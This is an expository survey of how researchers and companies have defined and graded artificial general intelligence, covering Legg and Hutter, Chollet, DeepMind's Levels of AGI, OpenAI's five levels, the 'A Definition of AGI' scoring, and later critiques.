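The reason is partly that $K(\mu)$ is not computable. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish.

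Legg and Hutter's defenders reply that a definition can be useful even if we can only approximate it. Bennett (2025) acknowledges in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that working approximations exist. One method is to generate programs at random, one binary digit at a time, and use them as test environments. A particular ten-digit program turns up half as often as a particular nine-digit one, so shorter programs get more weight, and an agent's average score estimates its intelligence. This is a good way to compare simple learning programs. It is less helpful for deciding whether a system could run a mine, because short random programs are nothing like a mine, and a program that simulated one would be so long that it would almost never turn up.

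A more serious objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. On another reference machine, the same three environments might have complexities of 6, 7 and 1. The environment that was the most complex would then be the simplest, with a weight of 0.5. The specialist that mastered it would score 0.5 and the generalist only 0.262, which reverses their ranking although neither agent has changed. Bennett points out that any software agent is optimal by this measure for some choice of reference machine.

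The usual reply relies on a theorem that any reference machine of the required kind can run programs written for any other with a translator, so the two complexities of an environment never differ by more than the translator's length. A translator of 20 binary digits hardly matters for an environment that takes a million digits to describe. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 20 digits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. The theorem therefore limits the effect of the choice of machine much less for weights than for complexity itself.

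Another reply is to agree on a very simple reference machine, with no features that favour a particular environment. This would exclude the most contrived cases, such as machines designed to give a chosen agent the top score, but several simple machines would remain, and someone would have to choose between them.

Bennett traces the problem to the idea that intelligence belongs to software alone. Whether a program succeeds also depends on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which somebody judges the result. He prefers to compare whole systems by the tasks they can complete. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This comparison needs no reference machine but, like Denning and Lewis's learning power, it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. Bennett still defines AGI by comparison with people, as a system that adapts at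 least as generally as a human scientist.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize "universal intelligence" for presenting a choice of values as a technical matter. For example, the measure gives more weight to success in a trivial game than to success in caring for a patient, because the game has a shorter description. That may be a sensible rule for a theory of learning, but few people would choose it to decide what machines should be good at.

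François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also uses the lengths of programs, and Bennett describes it as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet asked how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into new skills. He thought skill at particular tasks, including economically valuable ones, was a poor measure of intelligence because it doesn't show how much prior knowledge and practice the system needed. He also rejected the single threshold. He saw general intelligence as a matter of degree within a stated range of tasks, and thought it made no sense to set AGI as a goal in absolute terms.

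## Graded definitions of AGI since 2023

Chollet saw general intelligence as a matter of degree but did not divide it into levels. Google DeepMind published a grid of levels in 2023, and OpenAI drew up five levels in 2024. In 2025 and 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scoring ten mental abilities separately, which gives each system a cognitive profile. Graded definitions let people discuss a system's progress without first agreeing on whether it is an AGI.

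### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier accounts of AGI or something close to it, including the Turing test, Searle's strong AI and OpenAI's Charter, and drew six principles from them. Two of them are that a definition should focus on what a system can do, not how it does it, and that it should include both generality and performance. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that language models such as GPT-4 were already AGIs because they could do such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that range matters, but thought it was not enough while the models' code and mathematics were unreliable.

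The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" does not require an AGI to have physical abilities, although under its definition they make a system more general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed that an AGI should be able to cook in any kitchen, which would require a robot body. The paper does require metacognitive abilities, which involve a system's control over its own thinking, such as the ability to learn a new skill or recognize when to ask a person for help.

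The other three principles are about how to measure progress. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if the law or its owner stops it from doing them for real customers. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, although these are often harder to score than an exam. A definition should also describe the stages leading to AGI as well as AGI itself, as the standard levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

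The full grid is below, with examples from 2023 or earlier whose placement they called approximate.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU (1971), which moved simulated blocks on command | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
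| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson, detectors of abusive comments; the best language models at short essays and simple code | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be "artificial superintelligence") |

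The top level could also include tasks that no person can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

To grade a general system, an examiner would list tasks and have both the system and adults with the relevant skills do each one. This gives the system a percentile for every task. Its level is the highest it reaches on enough of the tasks, so the result depends on what counts as enough.

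On the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, a system's level depends on how many tasks it must perform at that level. For example, a system might reach the 90th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks, fall between the 50th and the 90th on 32, and stay below the 50th on 8. If a majority of the tasks is enough, it is an Expert AGI. If 90 are required, it is a Competent AGI, because it is at or above the 50th percentile on 92. If 95 are required, it is only an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues expected the required number to be very high, but they wrote elsewhere in the same paper that a majority would do for practical purposes.

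"Levels of AGI" (2023) leaves open which tasks a system should be tested on, how many it must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. It proposes a benchmark to which testers could keep adding tasks, but does not build one. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has, since an examiner only has to find ordinary tasks the system can't do.

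"Levels of AGI" (2023) rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But the Expert level requires a system to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which here should mean people who have learned to draw, a much higher bar. According to the paper, DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that get the best pictures out of it. The rating could therefore depend on whether an expert writes the prompts, to test the system's potential, or an ordinary user does, to make the test resemble real life.

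Morris and colleagues also placed older definitions on the grid. They thought Competent AGI best matched many of these, including Legg's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. They matched OpenAI's Charter with Virtuoso AGI. The Charter does not specify which humans an AGI must outperform, so a reader who takes it to mean typical workers could reasonably place it two levels lower.

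#### The scale of autonomy

Morris and colleagues gave autonomy a scale of its own, with six levels for how people and a system divide the work.

| Level | Who does what | Example | When they thought it likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
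| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when someone asks | Summarizing a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and a person gives guidance | Advancing a field of science | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works alone | A personal assistant that needs no supervision | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

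On the scale of Morris and colleagues, a chatbot is a consultant when a person asks it to summarize a report and a collaborator when they plan a project together, though its place on the grid stays the same. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* instead treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to act without outside direction, and describes each agent by a profile of its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. This approach suits someone who wants to regulate a product before anyone has used it, while Morris and colleagues' scale suits a hospital or school that has to decide how much to hand over to AI.

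"Levels of AGI" (2023) predicted that full autonomy would work only in systems at the Virtuoso level or above. In 2025, companies were already selling agents that worked for long stretches without supervision, though no general system was close to that level. These agents do not quite refute the forecast, because the paper's definition of a fully autonomous agent also requires it to behave as people intend without constant oversight and to know when to consult them.

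### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale for tracking its progress towards AI that can outperform people.

| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
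| 4 | Innovators | Help to invent new things |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

Executives told the staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2. They considered the scale a work in progress and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for feedback.

To grade a system on this scale, an examiner picks the highest level whose description fits. Each description is about a sentence long and comes without tasks or pass marks. Only level 2 has a defined comparison group, and even there the examiner has to decide which problems count as basic. At level 3, it is unclear whether an agent that works for three days and fails half the time would qualify. Level 5 doesn't specify the size of the organization, which could be a shop with four staff or a national health service.

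Each level also has a different criterion: conversation, problem-solving, autonomy, invention, and finally the scale of the work. Machines won't necessarily meet these criteria in order. AlphaFold has helped biologists make discoveries, but it can't hold a conversation. A language model might help to invent a drug while a chemist directs every step, long before it could work unsupervised for several days.

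OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, kept using the scale for a while. In September 2024 he said that the company had reached level 2 with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and that level 3 should follow fairly quickly. That November he said that the question of whether a system is AGI had become too coarse, so the company tried to use levels instead. His later forecasts followed the same order but did not number the levels. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and in June he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights.

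OpenAI does not seem to have published a test for any of the five levels. Its later milestones are more definite because they concern a single occupation. In September 2026 it said it had achieved a "research intern", which carries out research tasks while people choose the questions. That would put the system between an Agent and an Innovator.

### *A Definition of AGI* and its score out of 100

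In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and specifies exactly how many points a system should get for each ability.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. The theory draws on over a century of research into which mental test scores rise and fall together, since scores that do so probably reflect the same underlying ability. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as scanning a maze below those. Nearly all the major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow the theory to some extent.

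Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points. In people, skill at solving unfamiliar puzzles is a good guide to other abilities, but this may not hold for machines, so they did not give it extra weight. They published the scores below in 2025.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
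| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New puzzles, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping text, sounds and images in mind and changing them | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly without making them up | 4 | 4 |
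| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

#### How a system earns its points

The examiner adds up points for narrow abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, a system earns 2 points for deduction if it scores 86%, the human level, on a set of logic questions. It can earn up to 4 more on Raven's matrices, puzzles that require finding the rule behind a grid of shapes. The system does them once as pictures and once as descriptions in words. Each version earns no points below the median person's score, 1 point from there to the 90th percentile, and 2 points above that.

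Understanding what other people know and believe is worth 2 points. In one question, Mary picks up a tin of mouldy crisps, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that they are mouldy. Planning is worth 1 point, as is a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for the matrix problems and no marks for the card game, for a total of 7 points.

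Because points are awarded in steps, a small improvement can raise the total sharply and a large one may not change it. A system at the 49th percentile on both versions of the matrices gets no points, while one at the 50th gets 2. Hendrycks and colleagues called GPT-4's on-the-spot reasoning negligible, but its score of zero means only that it fell short of every pass mark.

The rise from 27 to 57 also depends on which abilities the score includes. Ten of the 30 extra points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not take in images or sound when it was graded. Counting only written work would have given a smaller rise from a higher starting point.

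Neither model scored any points for storing new memories. The tests for this ability check, for example, whether a system can recall an address mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of a story it read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the lack of this ability to amnesia. Users can get around the problem by having a model reread a long record every time, but this is expensive and fails when a job produces weeks of material. Hendrycks and colleagues called such workarounds "capability contortions" and warned that they make a system look more general than it is. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman likewise said that an AGI should keep learning from its use and that GPT-5 did not.

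#### What the scoring leaves to the examiner

Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. They let anyone grade a system with the best tests available at the time, and expected different people to arrive at different scores. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, but two published scores may not be comparable. Some pass marks are enough to show that a system has the ability being tested, provided that it has not memorized the answers, while others are only a minimum. The two sets of matrices they used are private, so nobody else can repeat that part exactly.

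Most graduates would fall short of the 100 points that are supposed to mark the level of a well-educated adult. Full marks for science require the top grade in two Advanced Placement subjects, university-level exams that American pupils take at school. That grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of those who sit the exam. Full marks for the matrices require the 90th percentile, and full marks for mathematics require multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that 100 points represent a "highly proficient" person and not simply someone with a degree. The tests are also in English and partly about American culture, so a well-educated adult in Jakarta would score slightly lower still.

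"A Definition of AGI" (2025) weights its ten cognitive abilities equally to favor breadth, and accepts that other weights could be reasonable. It recommends publishing the ten scores along with the total, since a system could score 90 out of 100 and still be badly impaired because it had no long-term memory.

"A Definition of AGI" (2025) leaves economic value out of its definition because products such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. It uses the term "Replacement AI" for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and "Recursive AI" for one that can do all of AI research without people. It does not assume that AGI has to come before every other important kind of AI.

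### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Levels of AGI, published their framework in March 2026. They thought that earlier attempts, including *A Definition of AGI*, did not cover all of human thinking and lacked solid comparisons with people. They drew on neuroscience, cognitive science and the psychology of testing to identify ten faculties.

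| Faculty | Some of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Recognizing objects, following speech |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and movements |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | Learning from rewards, from practice or by watching someone |
| Memory | Knowing facts, recalling events, forgetting what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
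| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, self-restraint, switching between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding suitably |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several of the other eight faculties, so a system that reasons badly will probably also lose marks under problem solving. General knowledge, which has its own 10 points in *A Definition of AGI*, falls under memory here. Speed is not a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and the network, though Burnell and colleagues wanted testers to measure it separately.

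#### The three stages

In the first stage, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data, and an independent body should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write the answer.

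In the second stage, a large sample of adults does the same tasks. In the third, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning, and the profile would show both figures without combining them.

Burnell and colleagues described three possible patterns. A system below the median person on one or more of the ten faculties will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They did not name any of these patterns as the threshold for AGI. They thought that even the last would need further scrutiny, since no sample includes every human ability.

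Few people would fit the second pattern, which requires scoring above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the real share is larger. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would fit. Most people would fit the first pattern, with at least one faculty below the median. Defining AGI by the second pattern would therefore require a machine to have a better all-round profile than most of the adults in the sample.

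#### What the framework still lacks

Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for three imaginary systems. They had not decided how to combine the results of many tasks into one score for a faculty. Averaging them is simplest, but a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each person or system might be more informative. They also wanted every score to have a margin of error, because a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to test and a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

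Tools also complicate testing. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Because the framework ranks whole systems, testers have to decide which tools to allow in each test.

The largest gap is in the tests. In a post on Google's blog the next day, Burnell and colleagues named the five of the framework's ten faculties for which good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They invited people to design tests in a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science, and planned to announce the results on 1 June. Until such tests exist and enough people have taken them, nobody can grade a system by this framework.

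### One researcher's marks for the rival definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration in Mexico, compared several definitions of AGI by asking how well each could settle a public dispute about whether a system qualifies. He used five criteria:

- whether competent people would agree on the result of the test
- whether the definition requires breadth
- whether it makes the role of autonomy explicit
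- how precisely it specifies what the system is compared with
- whether results from different years remain comparable

He marked each definition high, partial or low on every criterion, and refused to add up the marks because a total would hide the disagreements.

| Definition | Agreed result | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Comparable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than humans at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
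| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He put together the definition in the top row himself from common claims. It scored badly because anyone who makes such a claim can choose which tasks to use and which people to compare the system with. The Levels of AGI lost marks for having no benchmark but did well on autonomy, because that criterion rewards any explicit position and Morris and colleagues had stated that autonomy does not affect a system's level. Chollet's definition lost a mark for comparability because the ARC-AGI puzzles that test it became harder in their second version, so old and new scores can't be compared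 directly.

The high marks for *A Definition of AGI* seem generous. Hendrycks and colleagues expected different examiners to reach different scores, so a high mark for an agreed result is hard to justify. The pass marks are precise, but they describe someone well above the average graduate, so they don't quite match the standard in the definition. Partial marks on both criteria would put the paper level with the Levels of AGI or slightly behind.

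Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and marked them all himself. He conceded that his marking could not show whether other people would give the same marks, and published his rules so that others could check. He also pointed out that the criteria suit one purpose. A regulator who wants an early warning of danger might prefer a vaguer definition, even if it sometimes led to false alarms.

He did not score OpenAI's five levels or the 2026 framework. By his rules, the five levels would probably do badly on agreement and comparability, because no public document defines what they mean. The 2026 framework would do well on breadth and on the comparison with people, but could score only partial credit for an agreed result while half of its tests are missing.

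He also recorded who wrote each definition, who gains from the result, who decides whether a system has passed and who may change the rules. He did not treat a stake in the result as evidence that a definition is wrong. Companies that build AI wrote both the Charter and the Levels of AGI, while people from universities, companies and safety organizations wrote *A Definition of AGI*. None of the three provides for an outside body to check a claim that a system has passed.

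He tested the method on the claim that the systems of 2023 to 2025 were already AGIs because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim could succeed under the loose definition in the top row if everyone accepted the list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* also uses a well-educated adult as its standard but requires a match on all ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored 57 points. The Levels of AGI classed the systems of 2023 as Emerging. Judging the claim by the Charter required evidence about how much paid work the systems could take over.

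## What changed between the early scales and later definitions of AGI

Aguilera Briones compared recent definitions of AGI with one another. The older scales are harder to compare with those definitions because the definitions describe systems, while some of the scales ranked phases of a field, kinds of behaviour or theories of the mind. In the table, "body" means whether a machine has to sense and move in the physical world, and "inner mind" means whether its consciousness or way of thinking affects its level.

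| Scale or definition | Criterion | Reference class | Thing ranked | Body | Inner mind | Can anyone run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early scales** | | | | | | |
| Rosenblueth and colleagues, 1943 | Goal, feedback, prediction | None | A kind of behaviour | Movement is the main example | Ignored | Mostly, but the order of prediction is unclear |
| Turing, 1950 | Passing for a person in text | A person | A computer | Hidden from the judge | Replaced by the game | Yes, though he left many details open |
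| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | The cleverest person | A machine | Not needed | Ignored | No |
| Moravec, 1991–2003 | Computing power | Animals, then people | A generation of robots | Essential | Ignored | Only for computing speed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Speed, then quality of thought | A human mind | Any mind, including networks and enhanced people | Not needed | Ignored | Only for speed |
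| Harnad, 2000 | Likeness to a person | People in general | A machine as a theory of the mind | Essential from T3 | The reason for the scale | In principle, over a lifetime |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Forming concepts, redesigning itself | People, at the last stage | A self-improving system | Simulated surroundings | Part of the criterion | In part |
| Goertzel and Bugaj, 2006 | Stage of reasoning | Children | A learning system | Simulated | Part of the criterion | In part, with Piaget's tasks |
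| Hall, 2007 | Position relative to the human range | Individuals, then groups | Mostly phases of the field | Not needed | Affects style, not level | Roughly, above the human range |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Intelligence shown in behaviour | Average person, cleverest person, mouse | A system | Not needed | Set aside | Only with an agreed measure |
| Hintze, 2016 | Memory, models of self and others | None | A type of machine | Not needed | Required at the top | Not for the top two types |
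| **Definitions of AGI** | | | | | | |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Replacing human intelligence at work | The brain, and whoever does the work | A system | Depends on the work | Consciousness not needed | In part |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Solving new problems | None | A system | Not needed | Some self-understanding | No |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Reward across environments | None | An agent | Not needed | Ignored | Only approximately |
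| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Paid work | "Humans" | Highly autonomous systems | Unclear | Ignored | Not without a list of jobs |
| Chollet, 2019 | Efficiency at learning skills | Ordinary people, on his puzzles | A system | Not needed | Prior knowledge counts | Yes, for one kind of puzzle |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Percentile across tasks | Adults with the skill | A system | Optional | Consciousness not needed | Not yet |
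| *A Definition of AGI*, 2025 | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | A system | Not needed | Ignored | Yes, though examiners may differ |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | Ten mental faculties | A sample of adults | A system with its tools | Small part | Ignored | Not until testers have more tests |

### People and steps

Six of the eight definitions of AGI still use people as the standard of comparison. The exceptions are Goertzel and Pennachin's and Legg and Hutter's. The reason for using people is largely practical. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Goertzel, who wrote in 2015 that the idea of AGI has no essential tie to human characteristics, but that researchers usually aim for the human level because a concrete target is easier to evaluate.

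Later writers specified more exactly which people they were comparing machines with. Good imagined a cleverest person, who might be cleverest at physics and hopeless at languages. Testers can find the 90th-percentile level among adults who can write English by giving enough of them the same task.

The early definitions of AGI had a single threshold. Morris and colleagues reintroduced steps in 2023, but defined them by percentiles of human performance. Most steps in the early scales marked a new ability, such as correcting a movement by feedback, learning from a simulation or forming a concept without help, which gave engineers some idea of what to build next. Percentiles don't give this guidance, since a developer whose system is at the 50th percentile learns only that it should be better.

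Some recent work still uses steps like those in the early scales. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes levels for engineering work alone and draws on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to order tasks from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Like Goertzel and Bugaj's use of Piaget, this assumes that machines will find the steps difficult in the same order as people do. There is reason to doubt this, because language models can write a persuasive evaluation of a book while getting its plot wrong.

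### What the later definitions left out

Animals have almost disappeared as a standard of comparison. Moravec matched robots to lizards, mice and monkeys, Vinge used a dog as an example, and Chalmers used the gap between mice and people to describe how far above people a machine might be. None of the eight definitions of AGI compares a machine with an animal. Testers now want machines and people to do the same tasks from the same instructions, which a monkey cannot follow.

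This leaves a gap at the bottom, because the lowest level of AI in Morris and colleagues' grid begins at the ability of an unskilled human. A robot as resourceful as a wild chimpanzee would be an extraordinary achievement, but it has no obvious place in the "General" column. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard for AGI, since apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell.

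Hardware speed also dropped out of the definitions. Gubrud still required a system to match the brain's complexity and speed, but Morris and colleagues saw no need for this, because modern language models perform well without learning as people do. *A Definition of AGI* awards ten points for speed, measured by how quickly a system finishes simple tasks, whatever its hardware.

Computing power is still useful to regulators. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

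Most definitions of AGI also leave out seeing, moving and handling things in the physical world. Morris and colleagues observed that machines' physical abilities lagged behind their other abilities. They accepted that a machine might need a body to learn some things about the world, but treated this as a possible route to AGI, not as part of its definition. Of the five tests of AGI that Gary Marcus proposed, only cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen needs a body. The others are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs into symbolic form.

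OpenAI's Charter is less clear about whether its definition of AGI includes physical work. Morris and colleagues inferred that it probably does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI wrote the Charter in 2018, when it still had the division.

The question of whether a machine has a mind lost importance more gradually. Turing had set it aside in 1950, but Searle, Harnad and Hintze kept returning to it. Morris and colleagues left it out because scientists do not agree on how to detect consciousness in a machine, and because what a machine can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects on society.

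Some later definitions still include a machine's inner workings. Morris and colleagues require metacognitive abilities, although testers can check these from outside. Rosenbloom (2023) went further in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, which describes three nested levels of intelligence. An agent with "immediate" intelligence chooses the best action for its goals now, and one with "cumulative" intelligence also learns throughout its life. "Full-spectrum" intelligence adds many other human traits, including language, self-awareness and feelings. Rosenbloom defined self-awareness as an understanding of oneself and avoided the question of consciousness, but he found it unclear how a machine could have feelings.

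Leaving out the mind limits what anyone can conclude from a machine's level. People often assume that a more intelligent animal has a richer inner life, and give its suffering more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the link between intelligence and sentience may not hold for machines, so a system could have a very high AGI score without being able to suffer. A system with a low score might also deserve some concern.

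### What they added

Percentiles replaced words such as "far" and "much". They work well within the human range but can't distinguish between systems above it. If one program barely beats the world chess champion and a second could beat the first a thousand times in a row, both outperform every human, so they get the same level. Moravec, Vinge and Hall could have told them apart, at least roughly, by speed or by how many people each was equivalent to.

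The psychological tests in *A Definition of AGI* have a similar limitation, because psychologists developed them for people. According to Aguilera Briones, a century of testing shows that examiners can give such tests consistently, but not that the tests measure the same thing in a machine. For example, remembering a list of words takes effort for a person but almost none for a program that has the list in its input. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it obvious that this does not make them AGIs.

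Economic value was a criterion of some early definitions of AGI, but the older scales hardly used it. Hall estimated what an epihuman machine could earn, but only as an illustration. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, later proposed a "Modern Turing Test", in which a system receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Unlike Turing's test, it involves no comparison with a person, and nearly everyone would fail it. Morris and colleagues liked the length and complexity of the task but warned that a system aiming only for profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

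In the older scales, autonomy was usually part of the level. Hall expected advanced diahuman machines to decide for themselves what to learn, and Yudkowsky's self-improving system needed less and less help. Morris and colleagues made autonomy a separate scale, but OpenAI's Charter requires an AGI to be highly autonomous, and *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* counts completing long tasks with little intervention as part of evaluating AGI.

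### Where the categories nearly meet

Hall's diahuman phase, in which machines cross the human range, seems to correspond to Emerging and Competent AGI in Morris and colleagues' grid. Both cover machines that have passed an unskilled person at many things and a skilled one at some. But the diahuman phase lasts until machines learn as independently as the brightest people, so in terms of ability it would extend well into the Expert and Virtuoso levels. (Morris and colleagues now call the Virtuoso level "Exceptional".)

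The criteria also differ. "Levels of AGI" classed the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. By Hall's criterion of independent learning, they had barely entered the diahuman phase, even though they could write a better essay than many people.

Hall's category also allows for machines that do better at some tasks than others, whereas a single level in Morris and colleagues' table doesn't show this variation. They suggested that developers publish the full mix of results alongside the level. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts their table by adding a state between "narrow" and "general", which is closer to Hall's idea.

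Good's ultraintelligent machine is similar to a general system at the Superhuman level, which outperforms every human. Any machine that met Good's definition would reach this level, but a Superhuman system could fall short of the definition, because Good required the machine to be far ahead of people at every task. A system that beat the best human at every task by a tiny margin would be Superhuman on the grid. A system that lost to people at a few tasks might also reach the level, if the examiner did not require it to win at all of them.

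Because teams design machines, a system that had only just reached the Superhuman level might not start the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. Chalmers's AI+ is closer to that level than Good's machine is, because it sets no minimum margin by which a machine must surpass humans.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that far surpasses human-level AGI and has superhuman abilities in virtually every field. This is nearly the same as Bostrom's 1998 definition. One difference is that an ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, whereas Bostrom did not count a community as an intellect. Because the copies would share abilities and training, they can reasonably be considered closer to a single mind than a community of scientists is.

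The same paper uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as the median human, which is almost the same as Chalmers's "AI". Competent AGI is also defined by the 50th percentile, but of skilled adults, which is much more demanding. A Competent AGI might have to translate Finnish as well as the typical Finnish translator, prepare tax returns as well as the typical accountant and write code as well as the typical programmer. Perhaps no single person would qualify, depending on the list of tasks.

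### Strange intelligence

All these comparisons assume that we can rank machines and people by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, in which narrow AI is below people, AGI is level with them and superintelligence is above. Predictions of an intelligence explosion often rely on this model too, because they treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises over time. Chalmers's version of the argument avoids this problem because it requires only one ability to grow.

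Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general if it works for a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and we have no natural way to list or weight them. People would fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we don't count this against our intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists every kind of task anyway, weights each one and calculates that a machine has an intelligence of 3.56. Somebody else could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different number.

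How we weight abilities matters less when we compare people, because human abilities tend to be correlated. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one subject. In their sense, an intelligence is stranger the less it thinks like us. An octopus is stranger than a dog, but it still has to find food and a mate. AI did not evolve and has no such needs, so they consider it the strangest intelligence people have met.

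Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Many critics concluded that such programs understand nothing, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but don't lead anybody to conclude that people lack general intelligence.

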